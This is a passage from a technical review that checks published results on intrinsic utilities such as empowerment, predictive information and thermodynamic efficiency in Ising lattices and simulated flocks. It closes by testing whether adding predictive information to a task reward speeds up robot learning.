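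Predictive information in the Glauber result peaks at a coupling about a quarter below the critical value, well inside the disordered phase, so "near the critical point" describes it only loosely. At the critical point, predictive information is lower than in a lattice with almost no coupling. The transition does not produce the peak, because the entropy of the split depends only on four neighbouring spins and not on correlations across the lattice.

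Chen and Prokopenko also write that the two flipping rules gave similar results. That is true of the other three utilities, but for predictive information the best lattice has coupling under one rule and none under the other. Chen and Prokopenko treat the flipping rule as the counterpart of an agent's body. On that reading the difference isn't an error, but the degree of order that predictive information favours depends on the body.

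The length of the step matters at least as much. On average a spin's next turn comes 2,500 steps later, and by then each neighbour has had an even chance of a turn. If one compares the reading just before one turn with the reading just before the next, the predictive information at very weak coupling drops from 2.03 to 0.11 bits under Metropolis updating, and from 1.41 to 0.09 bits under Glauber. Nearly all of the disordered lattice's advantage came from holding the neighbours fixed. At moderate coupling the neighbours keep their directions for longer, so a lattice with some order would probably score higher than a disordered one in this version of the comparison.

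Changing the sensor can reverse the result. If a spin sensed its own direction, its predictive information under Glauber updating would be zero at very weak coupling and 0.40 bits at the critical point. At strong coupling, where the spin rarely switches, it would approach 1 bit, provided the observations lasted long enough to include both directions.

### Empowerment and surprise at strong coupling

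The empowerment result is robust for the chosen sensor. Average empowerment is 1 minus the chance of a two–two split, so it rises from 0.625 to 1 bit as coupling grows. The flipping rule makes no difference, because both rules lead to the same equilibrium and empowerment depends only on what a flip would do.

However, most of the rise has happened by the critical point, where empowerment is 0.92 bits, and perfect order adds less than a tenth of a bit more. If that last gain came with any drawback for the spin, the best coupling could easily be close to the transition. Empowerment is also calculated here over a horizon of only one step. A spin that flipped in a strongly coupled lattice would almost certainly flip back at one of its next turns, so its influence is easy to detect but short-lived.

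For active inference, Chen and Prokopenko calculated the ambiguity, which is the uncertainty about a spin's next reading given its action and the average spin of the lattice. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the score is −2.03 bits at very weak coupling and 0 at very strong coupling.

The score is high at strong coupling because the sensor always shows the same value, which leaves no uncertainty, so the score again reflects the frozen lattice's low entropy. The proposed explanation, that a site in an ordered lattice is more likely to predict the overall spin direction correctly, can't be the reason. A spin's energy stays the same if every spin in the lattice flips, so the sensor's reading carries no information about whether the lattice points up or down.

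### The missing preference

Chen and Prokopenko left the agent's preferences out of their active-inference run and state that they used only the intrinsic component, so the run did not test a hybrid utility. The comparison therefore covers four intrinsic utilities, and its third row provides no evidence about what active inference would favour in an agent with preferences.

Adding a preference can change which degree of order a measure favours. If a researcher runs the lattice at any coupling, records how often each reading occurs, and uses those frequencies as the preference, the risk term of expected free energy is zero at that coupling. The researcher can therefore place the minimum of the risk at any coupling they choose.

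Because the full expected free energy also contains the ambiguity, it is lowest, and so best, when the lattice is frozen, even if the preferred distribution $p^*$ comes from the critical lattice. On a large lattice the average spin hardly fluctuates, so knowing it barely helps to predict any single reading, and the expected free energy is very nearly the average of $-\log_2 p^*(S)$. When $p^*$ is taken from the critical lattice, where 63% of spins agree with all four neighbours, the expected free energy is 1.49 bits at the critical coupling. It is only 0.66 bits at very strong coupling, where the lattice is frozen and every spin always has the most preferred reading.

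A hybrid utility can favour disorder, order or an intermediate degree of order on the same lattice with the same sensor, depending on the preference. If the preference comes from a lattice with almost no coupling, disorder is better, because the expected free energy is 2.03 bits at that coupling and 4 bits at strong coupling. A strong preference for having exactly one dissenting neighbour favours a coupling of about 0.3, where 36% of spins have exactly one, compared with 25% at very weak coupling and 23% at the critical point.

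Even a flat preference affects the utility, which then equals the information a reading carries about the average spin. This information is zero in the frozen lattice and close to zero in the disordered one. In a finite lattice, it is probably highest near the critical point, where the size of the average spin varies most over time. If Chen and Prokopenko had flattened the preference instead of deleting it, the third row of their results might have looked like the fourth.

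### Checking the efficiency peak

The comparison relies mainly on thermodynamic efficiency, so this measure needs the closest check. Chen and Prokopenko estimated the lattice's entropy by taking the entropy of a 2 by 2 block, subtracting twice the entropy of a pair of spins, and adding the entropy of a single spin. They calculated the work by summing Fisher information from each coupling up to $J = 10$, which stood in for infinite coupling. Efficiency peaked slightly above the critical coupling, and the peak moved closer to it on larger lattices.

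They also derived a formula for the infinite lattice,

$$\eta(J) = \frac{\ln(1+\sqrt2)}{2}\,\frac{1}{|J-J_c|},$$

which is the same inverse law as for the Curie–Weiss magnet.

One can test both results against the exact solution of the lattice. The following check appears in neither this paper nor the later one by Chen and colleagues. Let $u(J)$ be the average number of agreeing pairs minus disagreeing pairs, per site. Each site has two pairs to its name, so $u$ rises from 0 in the uncoupled lattice to 2 in the perfectly ordered one. Per site, the Fisher information is the slope $u'(J)$ and the entropy falls at the rate $J\,u'(J)$. The work depends on the zero-response point, which gives two versions of the efficiency:

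$$\eta_0 = \frac{J\,u'(J)}{u(J)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta_\infty = \frac{J\,u'(J)}{2-u(J)}.$$

The first counts work from $J = 0$, as the 2026 paper does, and the second from infinite $J$, as the 2025 paper does.

At the critical point $u$ equals $\sqrt2$. Salas (2000), in *Exact Finite-Size-Scaling Corrections to the Critical Two-Dimensional Ising Model on a Torus*, gives this value along with small corrections for finite lattices. The denominators are therefore 1.41 and 0.59, and neither is zero. Only the slope becomes infinite, and it does so slowly:

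$$u'(J) \approx -2.55\ln|J-J_c| - 3.66.$$

The efficiency of an infinite lattice diverges at the critical point, as Chen and Prokopenko say, but it grows as the logarithm of the distance to that point, not as the inverse of the distance.

Their derivation went wrong by replacing the free energy with its singular part, the part that behaves irregularly at the critical point. This is valid in the numerator, where the singular part dominates, but in the denominator it assumes that the work vanishes at the transition. The work does vanish there in the Curie–Weiss magnet, but on the square lattice the smooth part of the free energy contributes a constant. Dropping this constant leaves a logarithm in both the numerator and the denominator, and these cancel to leave only the inverse distance.

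The difference is large even at moderate distances (the last two columns average the values just above and just below the critical point):

| Distance from $J_c$ | Published formula | Work counted from $J=0$ | Work counted from infinite $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.001 | 441 | 4.3 | 10.5 |

On a finite lattice, the efficiency has a finite peak. According to Salas, the Fisher information per site at the critical point grows with the logarithm of the lattice's side. Counted from zero, the efficiency at the critical coupling should be about 2.8 for a side of 25 spins, 3.4 for 50 and 3.7 for 75. The peak stops growing once the correlation length reaches the size of the lattice, so if the published formula were right, tripling the side should roughly triple the peak.

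Chen and colleagues simulated these three sizes, but varied $J$ in steps of 0.05. Their closest value to the critical coupling was 0.45, which is too far away to tell the two kinds of growth apart. They calculated the efficiency in three ways, and each version peaked near the critical coupling. The version with Fisher information in both numerator and denominator gave much higher values than the others and depended more on lattice size. Since the three formulas are algebraically identical, these differences must come from estimation errors.

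### Whether the critical peak is the highest

A slower divergence would not matter much if the critical point were still optimal, but that depends on where one starts counting work.

At strong coupling nearly all spins agree, and the only disorder consists of single spins that point the wrong way. Each site has a chance of $e^{-8J}$ of being such a spin, and each reversed spin lowers the count of agreeing minus disagreeing pairs by 8. So $u \approx 2 - 8e^{-8J}$, and its slope is $64e^{-8J}$. Counted from infinite $J$, the efficiency is

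$$\eta_\infty \approx \frac{J\cdot 64\,e^{-8J}}{8\,e^{-8J}} = 8J.$$

The entropy still to be lost and the work still to be done both shrink towards zero, but their ratio keeps rising.

| Coupling $J$ | Work counted from $J=0$ | Work counted from infinite $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.4407 (critical, 50 by 50 lattice) | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 16.0 |

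Counted from zero, the efficiency has one clear peak, at the transition. Counted from infinity, it has a local peak at the transition, falls to 5.6, and then rises above its critical-point value at a coupling just above 1. At $J = 2$, the end of the range that Chen and Prokopenko simulated, it is nearly twice as high as at the critical point. The critical peak grows so slowly with lattice size that the lattice would need a side of about 2,900 spins for the peak to equal the value at $J = 2$. A strong enough coupling would still give a higher efficiency than the critical peak on a lattice of any size.

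Chen and Prokopenko nevertheless report that the efficiency is highest near the critical coupling. The likely reason is that their simulation was too small to measure the rise. They calculated entropy from the final state of each run, giving a total of 250,000 spins for each value of $J$. On average, about 84 of these would be reversed single spins at $J = 1$, between one and two at $J = 1.5$, and 0.03 at $J = 2$. They mention that their efficiency values are noisier than the other measures and that the noise increases above the critical point.

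Always counting from zero would not rescue the principle of super-efficiency. Chen and Prokopenko's argument concerns scarce energy that a group has to spend. Counting from zero is the natural choice for a magnet, given its ordinary energy function, but the lattice then *releases* work as it becomes ordered, as with the two birds. The efficiency with the clean critical peak is then the order gained per unit of work released, so a high value means that the lattice releases little work for the order it gains. Strengthening the coupling requires work only if one counts from infinity, and then the efficiency is highest at the strongest coupling.

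This seems to be a serious problem for the principle, at least as an argument about the work required. The numerator is less affected, because a small increase in coupling near the transition removes a lot of entropy under either convention, and for any other choice of zero. But this result is about sensitivity, which physicists knew to peak near the transition long before the ratio of sensitivity to work was introduced.

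### A fifth measure, on the disordered side

Another information measure has been a rival to the view that everything interesting happens at the critical point itself. In 2013, Barnett, Lizier and colleagues, in *Information flow in a kinetic ising model peaks in the disordered phase*, studied how much the rest of the lattice influences each spin. They used a form of transfer entropy, the information that one thing's present state gives about another's next state, beyond what the second thing's own present state already gives. For a spin $\sigma_i$ and the whole lattice $\boldsymbol\sigma$, this is

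$$I\big(\sigma_i(t+1);\boldsymbol\sigma(t)\,\big|\,\sigma_i(t)\big).$$

They conjectured that in systems of many interacting parts, mutual information generally peaks at the transition, but information flow peaks before it, while the system is still disordered. Their simulations of the Ising lattice with Glauber updating confirmed this. *Anatomy of a Spin* (2015) gives the temperature of the information flow peak as 2.354, in units where the critical temperature is 2.269. The corresponding couplings are 0.425 at the peak and 0.441 at the transition.

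The gap is small, but it isn't specific to one flipping rule. *Rényi Information flow in the Ising model with single-spin dynamics* (2014) reports the same pattern under Metropolis updating on lattices with sides of 8 to 256 spins. The flow between a pair of spins peaks at the critical temperature, and the flow from the whole lattice peaks above it. *Anatomy of a Spin* uses no flipping rule and measures the fraction of a spin's local randomness that becomes information shared with other spins. This fraction also peaks in the disordered phase, apparently at the same temperature.

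*Information Flow in First-Order Potts Model Phase Transition* (2018) offers an explanation, using a generalised Ising model in which each spin can have more than two states. Spins influence one another only along the boundaries between patches of agreeing spins, because inside a patch a spin's own state already predicts its next one. As the temperature falls, each neighbour has more influence, but there is less boundary. Information flow is zero in the fully ordered lattice, because it has no boundaries, and in the fully disordered one, because neighbours have no influence even though nearly all of the lattice is boundary. The flow therefore peaks somewhere between the two, but not necessarily at the transition. In the simulations, the peak moved to the transition only where the transition was strongly discontinuous.

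*Synergy as a warning sign of transitions* (2019) splits the flow into redundancy, the information that several spins each carry on their own, and synergy, the information they carry only in combination. Redundancy peaks at the critical temperature, while synergy peaks in the disordered phase, and three spins are enough to detect it. Flocks may not follow the same pattern. *Information flow in finite flocks* (Brown and Bossomaier, 2018) found no peak on the disordered side over long observation times.

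If information flow were a utility, it would favour a lattice slightly less ordered than the critical one, with a coupling of 0.425 rather than 0.441. A rough measurement of a flock's order could hardly distinguish the two, so "near criticality" is compatible with several different utilities. Barnett and colleagues propose information flow as an early warning, not a utility, for sudden transitions to order such as a market crash or some kinds of epileptic seizure. A brain approaching a seizure would pass through the peak in information flow without benefiting from it, so "near criticality" is also compatible with no utility.

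### A peak is not a mechanism

In all these simulations, the researcher chooses the coupling $J$ and keeps it constant while the lattice settles. A peak in a measure therefore shows only which coupling would be favoured if something selected for that measure.

Even with such selection, the outcome could depend on the starting point. Suppose that small mutations changed the coupling of a 50 by 50 lattice and that selection favoured efficiency counted from infinite $J$. A lattice that started with weak coupling would evolve to the critical peak and stay there, since every small step away would reduce its efficiency, while one that started above 0.55 would evolve towards ever stronger coupling. The first case is probably the best argument for the principle under that convention, because it shows that a group that begins disordered would stop at the transition.

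The system may also fail to reach equilibrium. Chen and Prokopenko started every run with all spins aligned, because a strongly coupled lattice that starts at random can get stuck in separate patches. In their test, such lattices had not settled after 20 million steps. So if a utility favours strong coupling, a disordered group that adopted strong coupling might stay divided into patches for a very long time, with less order than calculated for the optimum.

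Finally, the calculation compares whole lattices, and all spins within a lattice have the same $J$. It does not show what would happen if one spin could change its own coupling while its neighbours kept theirs.

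## What order appears when each member of a group maximises its own utility?

Each member of a flock or colony chooses its own actions, and each choice changes what the others can sense and do. The resulting order may be one that no member would have chosen, as when the surprise-minimising agents ended up milling around a common centre.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, proposed empowerment as a utility for each member of a group to maximise. They wanted to know why agents would come together if nobody rewards them for it. Other agents reduce an agent's empowerment by getting in its way, which removes options. But they can also add options if the agent is able to influence and perceive them, as with a box that it can push and see.

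### Freedom and constraint on a grid

In their first experiment, two agents moved on an 8 by 8 grid with wrap-around edges. Each sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's, with some noise, and neither could move onto cells that the other occupied. One-step empowerment increased as the agents sensed more of each other. It also increased with body size, and therefore with collision frequency, until the agents were so large that they could hardly move. Neither sensing nor collisions alone increased empowerment.

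Capdepuy and colleagues conclude that agents must both interact and share information to benefit from company. This conclusion depends heavily on their use of context-free empowerment, which averages over all starting positions. An agent alone on a wrap-around grid is equally likely to end up in any cell whichever way it moves, so its context-free empowerment is zero. If it knows where it starts, its four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is 2 bits without sensor noise. The gains from company were all below 0.02 bits, and a neighbour would probably be mostly an obstacle to an agent that knew its position.

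The second experiment had up to about a hundred agents, which moved at random and sensed only how crowded the nearby cells were. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, whether or not the calculation included what an agent had sensed before it moved. Agents have almost nothing to sense on a nearly empty grid and almost no room to move on a nearly full one. The best density depended on the sensor's range when the calculation included the earlier reading. Capdepuy and colleagues compare this to an ecological niche, since an animal's senses would determine the conditions in which it has most control.

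The agents pursued empowerment only in the third experiment. A thousand of them moved on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and each sensed only the number of agents in the 7 by 7 square around it. The computer recorded all moves, used the record to calculate the empowerment of each possible count, and had the agents move towards the counts with the highest values. It updated these values every million moves. Dense clusters formed. Some had a ring of agents around them like a membrane, and others pulsed between high and low density.

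The clusters changed the record, which changed the values and therefore the behaviour that had produced the clusters. Sometimes this feedback stabilised a structure for a while, but in every case so far the agents eventually switched to a new rule and built something else. Self-interested agents can evidently create group structure, but maximising utility did not lead these agents to settle on one structure.

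### Two switches and one lamp

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) treats two agents as two senders that share one channel. Suppose, for example, that a staircase has one lamp and a switch at each end of the stairs. If one person leaves their switch alone, the other has full control of the lamp and 1 bit of empowerment. If one person flips their switch at random, the other has no control and zero bits. However they behave, the lamp can carry at most 1 bit in total from the two of them.

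Coordination sometimes raises the combined total. Suppose two agents stand side by side in a row of cells and can't occupy the same cell. If each must step left or right, their moves carry at most 2 bits, with or without coordination. Coordination becomes useful if each may also stay put, which allows six possible outcomes. Independent agents can then convey at most 2.5 bits, whereas coordinated agents can make all six outcomes equally likely and convey 2.58 bits.

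This gain belongs to the pair as a whole. Agents can coordinate only if they share some information, such as a signal both have seen. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that if one discounts this shared information, coordination never raises the combined total. It can still change how the agents divide the total, for example by letting them take turns. A selfish agent may therefore want to know what the other will do even when coordination adds nothing to what the two convey together.

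### Other agents as interference

In April 2026, Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin extended empowerment to larger groups with continuous movements. Their paper, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treats the actions of other agents as interference, much as one radio conversation is noise to another on the same frequency. The future sensor reading of agent $n$ is

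$$S_n = T_{nn}A_n + \sum_{m\neq n}T_{nm}A_m + Z_n.$$

The matrix $T_{nn}$ describes how the agent's own actions affect its reading, $T_{nm}$ describes the effect of agent $m$'s actions, and $Z_n$ is sensor noise. As in the single-agent method, these matrices come from the path the system would follow if no agent acted.

With one action per agent, and with all effects and the sensor noise set to 1, the empowerment of agent 1 is

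$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{P_1}{1+P_2}\right),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the powers available to the two agents. An agent with a power of 3 has 1 bit on its own and 0.40 bits beside an equally strong agent. Beside an agent with a power of 15 it has only 0.12 bits, while the stronger agent has 1.12.

When agents have many possible actions, each must divide its power among them. The best division depends on where the interference is, which depends on how the other agents divide their power. The agents take turns using water-filling to find their own best division, treating the others' divisions as fixed, and repeat this until no division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own division. Under certain conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and this procedure always reaches it.

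This equilibrium concerns the hypothetical actions used to score a situation, not the agents' real actions. Each agent chooses the real action that it expects to increase its score most at the next step, assuming nobody else acts in that step. The pattern a group settles into therefore may not be an equilibrium in the same sense.

Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent applied torque at its own hinge, sensed its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. An upright pendulum has high empowerment because its balance is unstable, so even a weak push greatly changes its later angle.

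If one agent was much stronger than the other, it tended to stand upright and use the tendon to hold the weaker one down. If they had similar strength, both could stand and had high empowerment, though generally less than an agent that dominated a weaker partner. When Shah and colleagues had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent could stand with less torque than it needed when both were selfish.

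### Two opposing streams

The second system was a flock of 125 agents that started with random headings and flew at constant speed. A rule like that of Vicsek and colleagues turned each agent towards its neighbours' headings. Each agent could also turn on its own, and again sensed only its own heading. Under the alignment rule alone, the order parameter rose close to 1 while average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, average empowerment stayed much higher and the order parameter remained near 0.

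The agents still organised themselves, first into thin filaments and then into a single band, in which two streams travelled in opposite directions. The usual order parameter misses this structure because the opposing velocities cancel. One can detect it by doubling every heading before averaging, as physicists do for liquid crystals. Headings of 0° and 180° then become 0° and 360°, which are the same direction, so two perfectly opposed streams score 1. Shah and colleagues show the two streams through the distribution of headings.

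They explain the low order parameter by the loss of individual control in an aligned flock. A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how flying against one's neighbours can preserve it. Suppose an agent with heading $\theta$ has one neighbour that keeps a fixed heading $\varphi$, and the pull of alignment turns the agent at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sin(\varphi-\theta).$$

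When the agent turns slightly, the pull brings it back if the two are aligned but turns it further if they are exactly opposed. After one unit of time, a 1° turn shrinks to 0.37° when they are aligned and grows to 2.7° when they are opposed. An agent flying against its neighbour is therefore unstable, much like an upright pendulum. If the neighbour can also turn, its turns grow too and count as interference, which reduces the advantage of flying in opposite directions but doesn't remove it.

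This explains the low order parameter but not why there are exactly two streams, since three groups with headings 120° apart would also cancel out.

It does fit a further run with 100 agents, in which one leader maximised its own empowerment and the others maximised the leader's. The leader flew in the opposite direction to the flock, and the others aligned with one another. A leader is most sensitive to its own small turns when all its neighbours agree and it opposes them. The others gave up their own freedom of direction to create these conditions. Agents can thus produce an order parameter close to 1 by maximising another agent's empowerment.

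### Flocks that keep their views open

In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) obtained aligned flocks from a closely related utility, which they call future state maximisation. Each agent is a disk with a ring of 40 light sensors, moving on an infinite plane. A sensor reads dark if other agents cover more than half of its field and light otherwise. At every step, an agent can fly straight at one of three speeds or turn 15° left or right. For each of these five actions, it works out every position it could reach within four steps and what it would see there if all the others flew straight. It then takes the action that leads to the most different views. Positions reachable only through a collision don't count.

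For a deterministic agent, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings it can reach, so this utility differs mainly in also counting views along the way. The choice of sensor keeps the flock together. Each action leads to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 future positions. An agent with nobody in sight has the same empty view from all of them, so its count is 1. A single neighbour can darken a sensor only within about 25 body radii. Two agents flying in opposite directions at the usual speed of 10 radii per step separate by this distance in less than a step and a half. An agent that travels with its neighbours keeps them in view, and can see them from many angles by moving slightly forwards, backwards or sideways.

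High order in the present allows great variety in the future. Flocks of 50 agents had an order parameter of about 0.98, although the utility does not reward alignment or staying together. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control. The agents also kept a density at which each saw roughly equal amounts of light and dark. This balance allows more possible views, because 20 of the 40 sensors can be dark in about 138 billion ways, but four can be dark in only 91,390.

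However, the simulations don't show a flock forming out of disorder. Agents that started too scattered or too poorly aligned to foresee the ordered state within their horizon broke up into smaller groups. In the 800 runs that Charlesworth and Turner used to train a neural network, the initial headings had a standard deviation of 30° around a common direction, which already gives an order parameter of about 0.87. The utility maintained and improved this initial alignment.

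The neural network addresses a different objection, that no bird could work out hundreds of future views several times a second. It learned from 10 million decisions to choose an action using only an agent's speed and its current and previous views. The flocks it produced closely resembled the originals. An animal could in principle inherit or learn such a shortcut.

Devereux and Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, replaced the number of views with their entropy over all possible paths. The count and the entropy can rank actions differently. An action that leads to four views, one of which occurs 97% of the time, has an entropy of 0.24 bits, while an action that leads to two equally common views has an entropy of 1 bit. Fast agents with moderate turning again formed aligned flocks. With other speeds and turning angles, the groups were disordered or rotated,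 so the order depended on how the agents could move, even with the same sensor and utility.

Devereux and Turner also added noise to flocks of 250 agents with a horizon of six steps. Random errors of about 12° in the agents' flight destroyed the alignment, while errors in their predictions of one another's flight had to reach about 45° to do so. Small prediction errors made the flock more ordered, and errors of 5° to 7° roughly halved its shortfall from perfect alignment. This is probably because the agents' neighbours don't fly perfectly straight, so predictions with about the right amount of randomness are more accurate on average.

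Maximising path entropy doesn't bring these flocks to their transition between order and disorder. Without noise, they are deep in the ordered state. In the 2019 simulations, the distance over which velocities were correlated grew with the size of the flock. Charlesworth and Turner note that systems near criticality also show this, but a flock can have such correlations throughout its ordered state if its common heading is free to drift.

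The result changes again if agents keep their possible paths open rather than their views. In the simulations in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017), agents affect one another only as obstacles. When 800 agents considered paths shorter than their own diameter, they remained scattered at random. With longer paths they formed short chains, then a labyrinth, and finally a network of cells when the paths reached about ten diameters. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) similarly describes very simple agents that join into one large polymer-like structure. Both groups become ordered in space without forming a flock.

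### Learning from a neighbour's move

Flocking can also result from a search for information about something outside the flock. Salge and Polani (2011), in *Local Information Maximisation creates Emergent Flocking Behaviour*, placed 20 agents on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with food in one of them. Each agent tracked the probability that each cell held the food and made the move that it expected would most reduce its uncertainty about the food's location. In one version, agents also learned by watching each other move. An agent that moves north has usually ruled out some cells to the south, so an agent that sees the move should consider food to the north more likely.

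| Behaviour | Alignment | Other agents in view | Collisions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.23 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Searching alone | 0.29 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Searching and learning from others | 0.39 | 1.68 | 0.49 |

Agents that learned from others moved in more similar directions and stayed closer together, but collided less. Salge and Polani suggest that they kept apart because a neighbour's move already reveals most of what an agent could learn near that neighbour. The effect is modest compared with the order of 0.98 in the visual flocks. The utility is also less general, since someone had to choose food as what the agents learn about.

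Salge and Polani suspect that such agents could convince one another of something that none of them has evidence for. Suppose an agent thinks the food is equally likely to be north or south, and each northward move it sees multiplies the odds of north by 1.5. If a neighbour goes north at random and the two then keep copying each other, five such observations raise the probability of north to 88%. The flock would be well aligned and its members more certain, but none of them would have learned anything about where the food is.

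### Why the results disagree

The visual flocks and the opposing streams come from similar utilities, but differ partly because their agents have different sensors. A visual agent loses most of its possible views if it leaves its neighbours, because each view depends on where they are. An agent that senses only its own heading has no such loss when its neighbours disappear from sight.

The other part is the alignment force, which in the simulations of Shah and colleagues acts on every agent and undoes its turns, so the agents try to escape it. The simulations of Charlesworth and Turner have no such force. Their agents align because doing so serves their own utility, and each remains free to turn at any time. Alignment reduces control in the simulations of Shah and colleagues because it comes with a constraint. The experiments don't show how alignment without that constraint would affect an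 agent that senses only its heading.

Spins in the Ising lattice have the highest empowerment at strong coupling even though their neighbours influence them, which at first seems to fit neither explanation. In Chen and Prokopenko's mapping, a spin senses its energy, so a flip is easiest to detect when all four neighbours agree. But the spin reads its sensor immediately after it acts, before the neighbours have had any effect.

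Suppose instead that the spin chooses whether to flip, then takes one turn under the Metropolis rule, and only then reads its energy. At very weak coupling, the turn almost always reverses the spin, so the choice is as detectable as before and the average empowerment is still 0.63 bits. At strong coupling, the spin ends up in agreement with its neighbours whatever it chose, so its empowerment is zero instead of the previous 1 bit. With the same lattice, sensor and formula, a slightly longer horizon therefore makes the spin prefer disorder to order.

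The same definition of empowerment applies to a spin, a pendulum or a bird, but the order it favours does not carry over from one system to another. This limits what a universal utility can explain. Anyone who explains a flock's alignment by its members' empowerment must also specify their sensors, horizon and bodies, and justify these choices by something other than the alignment they produce.

### Whether individual gain is group gain

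In the flock of 125, selfish behaviour raised the average empowerment above that of the aligned flock, so both the individuals and the group gained. With the pendulums, two agents of similar strength could both do well, but a strong agent gained its position at a weak one's expense.

Even in the flock, the average covers only each member's control over its own heading, and leaves out any protection from predators or shared knowledge that a flock might provide. Klamser and Romanczuk's simulation showed that this gap can be large, since selection on individual prey made the flock worse at avoiding the predator.

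One way to avoid a conflict is to define the utility for the whole group. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, consider a group that must choose between two doors without knowing which leads to more options. If one door leads to four options and the other to one, 80% of the group should take the better door to spread evenly over all the options. According to Mann and Garnett, the rule that maximises the group's path entropy over both possibilities is a mixture of two binomial distributions. In this example, the group behaves as if it had guessed which door was better, and each member takes that door with a probability of 80%.

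In a group of ten, an even split then happens only 2.6% of the time, compared with 25% if each member tossed its own coin. The members largely agree, although none has its own reason to prefer one door. *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents* (2017) likewise reports recognisable teamwork in a simulated game based on Ultimate Frisbee when players maximise their team's empowerment. But we must also explain why members would serve a group-level utility. A designer can program robots to do so, whereas in animals, serving the group would have to benefit the individuals or their relatives.

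Members may also want different things. Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, gave some agents in a visual flock of 50 a preferred direction, which makes their utility a hybrid one. Two small groups preferred directions on either side of the flock's initial heading. Each informed agent maximised

$$\omega\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{M} + \mathcal{S},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is its velocity, $\mathbf{M}$ is a unit vector in the preferred direction, $\omega$ is the strength of the preference and $\mathcal{S}$ is the path entropy of its views.

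The flock stayed together when preferences were weak. With stronger preferences, informed agents led some of the others away, and with very strong ones the informed agents left alone. A larger angle between the preferred directions had the same effect as a stronger preference. This follows from the formula. With $\omega = 0.5$ and a speed of 10, turning 11° toward its preferred direction gains an agent 1 nat if it is flying at right angles to that direction, but only 0.1 nats if it is 11° off.

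Turley and Turner then added a reward for aligning with the four nearest neighbours. A moderate reward kept the flock together much better. Increasing it further made the flock slightly more likely to split, because only the entropy term gives agents a reason to stay near the group as a whole. When the alignment reward dominated, the flock could break into several groups, each well aligned internally. An intermediate weight for alignment therefore gave the best cohesion, which was the only thing they measured.

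### Testing the models on real flocks

Shah and colleagues propose fitting models of this kind to recorded flocks and swarms to test whether intrinsic motivation explains their movement better than alignment rules alone. Starling flocks align and stay together, so even a rough comparison shows that agents that sense only their own heading and resist a pull towards alignment are a poor model of them.

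The visual flocks match starlings much more closely. Their order parameter is within 1% of a typical value for starlings, their correlations grow with flock size in the same way, and they have a similar balance of light and dark. This last similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Turley and Turner explain, the cameras that record starlings in three dimensions can follow individual birds only if the flock is no denser than this. The recordings would therefore leave out denser flocks even if they were common.

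A close fit would also mean little if the researcher could choose the sensor and the horizon freely, since these choices alone can produce aligned flocks, opposing streams or cells. It would be more convincing to base the sensor on what biologists know about starling vision, estimate the horizon from one set of flights and use it to predict other flights. The path-entropy model also predicts that a group's form depends on its members' speed and agility, which researchers could check by comparing species.

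Even then, a good fit would not show that birds evaluate their future views. Charlesworth and Turner's neural network behaves almost identically without looking ahead, and a bird following simple rules of attraction and alignment might too. The explanations differ most when a bird's view changes but its neighbours' movements don't, for example when a flock passes a building that hides part of the sky. A bird that responds only to its neighbours' headings would not react to the building, whereas a bird that keeps its future views open should change course.

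## Does adding an intrinsic measure to a task reward help?

A robot learning a task usually starts by trying random movements. If the task is hard, nearly all of these earn no reward, so the robot cannot tell which came closest to success. Predictive information might provide some guidance if the regular movements it favours, such as legs swinging in step, are useful for the task.

To test whether the intrinsic term helps, one can train the same robot with and without it and compare the task reward the robot earns. With the term, the robot might learn sooner, perform better after training, or cope better with damage and unfamiliar conditions. It may gain one of these benefits without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

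### Learning sooner

Zahedi and colleagues ran the most direct tests. They gave each controller the total reward

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{\text{task}}(t) + \gamma\,R_{\max}\,\frac{I}{I_{\max}},$$

where $I$ is the one-step predictive information over a trial of $T$ steps, $I_{\max}$ is its theoretical maximum, and $R_{\max}$ is the most task reward that a trial could bring. The weight $\gamma$ is therefore the largest possible intrinsic reward as a fraction of the largest possible task reward.

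The first task was to balance the pole on the moving cart. The controller earned reward only while the pole was within 5° of upright, up to 2 points per step if the cart was also at the centre. A 20-second trial had 2,000 steps, so $R_{\max}$ was 4,000 points. A weight of 1.25% could add at most 50 points, equal to the reward for a quarter of a second of perfect balancing.

Zahedi and colleagues tested four neural networks, with 100 runs per setting. In the most successful network, giving predictive information a weight of 1.25% to 5% sped up learning over the first 4,000 of 10,000 rounds. After that, the runs without predictive information overtook those at 5% and soon caught up with those at 2.5% and 3.75%. Only the runs at 1.25% stayed ahead. None of these differences was statistically significant.

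The second task was deliberately easy. A six-legged robot had to walk as far as possible across flat ground. Its controller had only 32 adjustable parameters and was of a type already known to produce good walking. Any improvement in gait immediately increased the reward. Adding predictive information to the reward made no visible difference at any weight.

In the third task, a similar robot had to climb out of a walled trap. Its controller had 156 parameters and no built-in rhythm, and the task reward depended only on how far it got beyond the trap. Each setting had 30 runs. When the intrinsic measure was added with a weight of 1%, the robot learned to get 5 metres clear of the trap much sooner, and the difference was largest for the highest walls.

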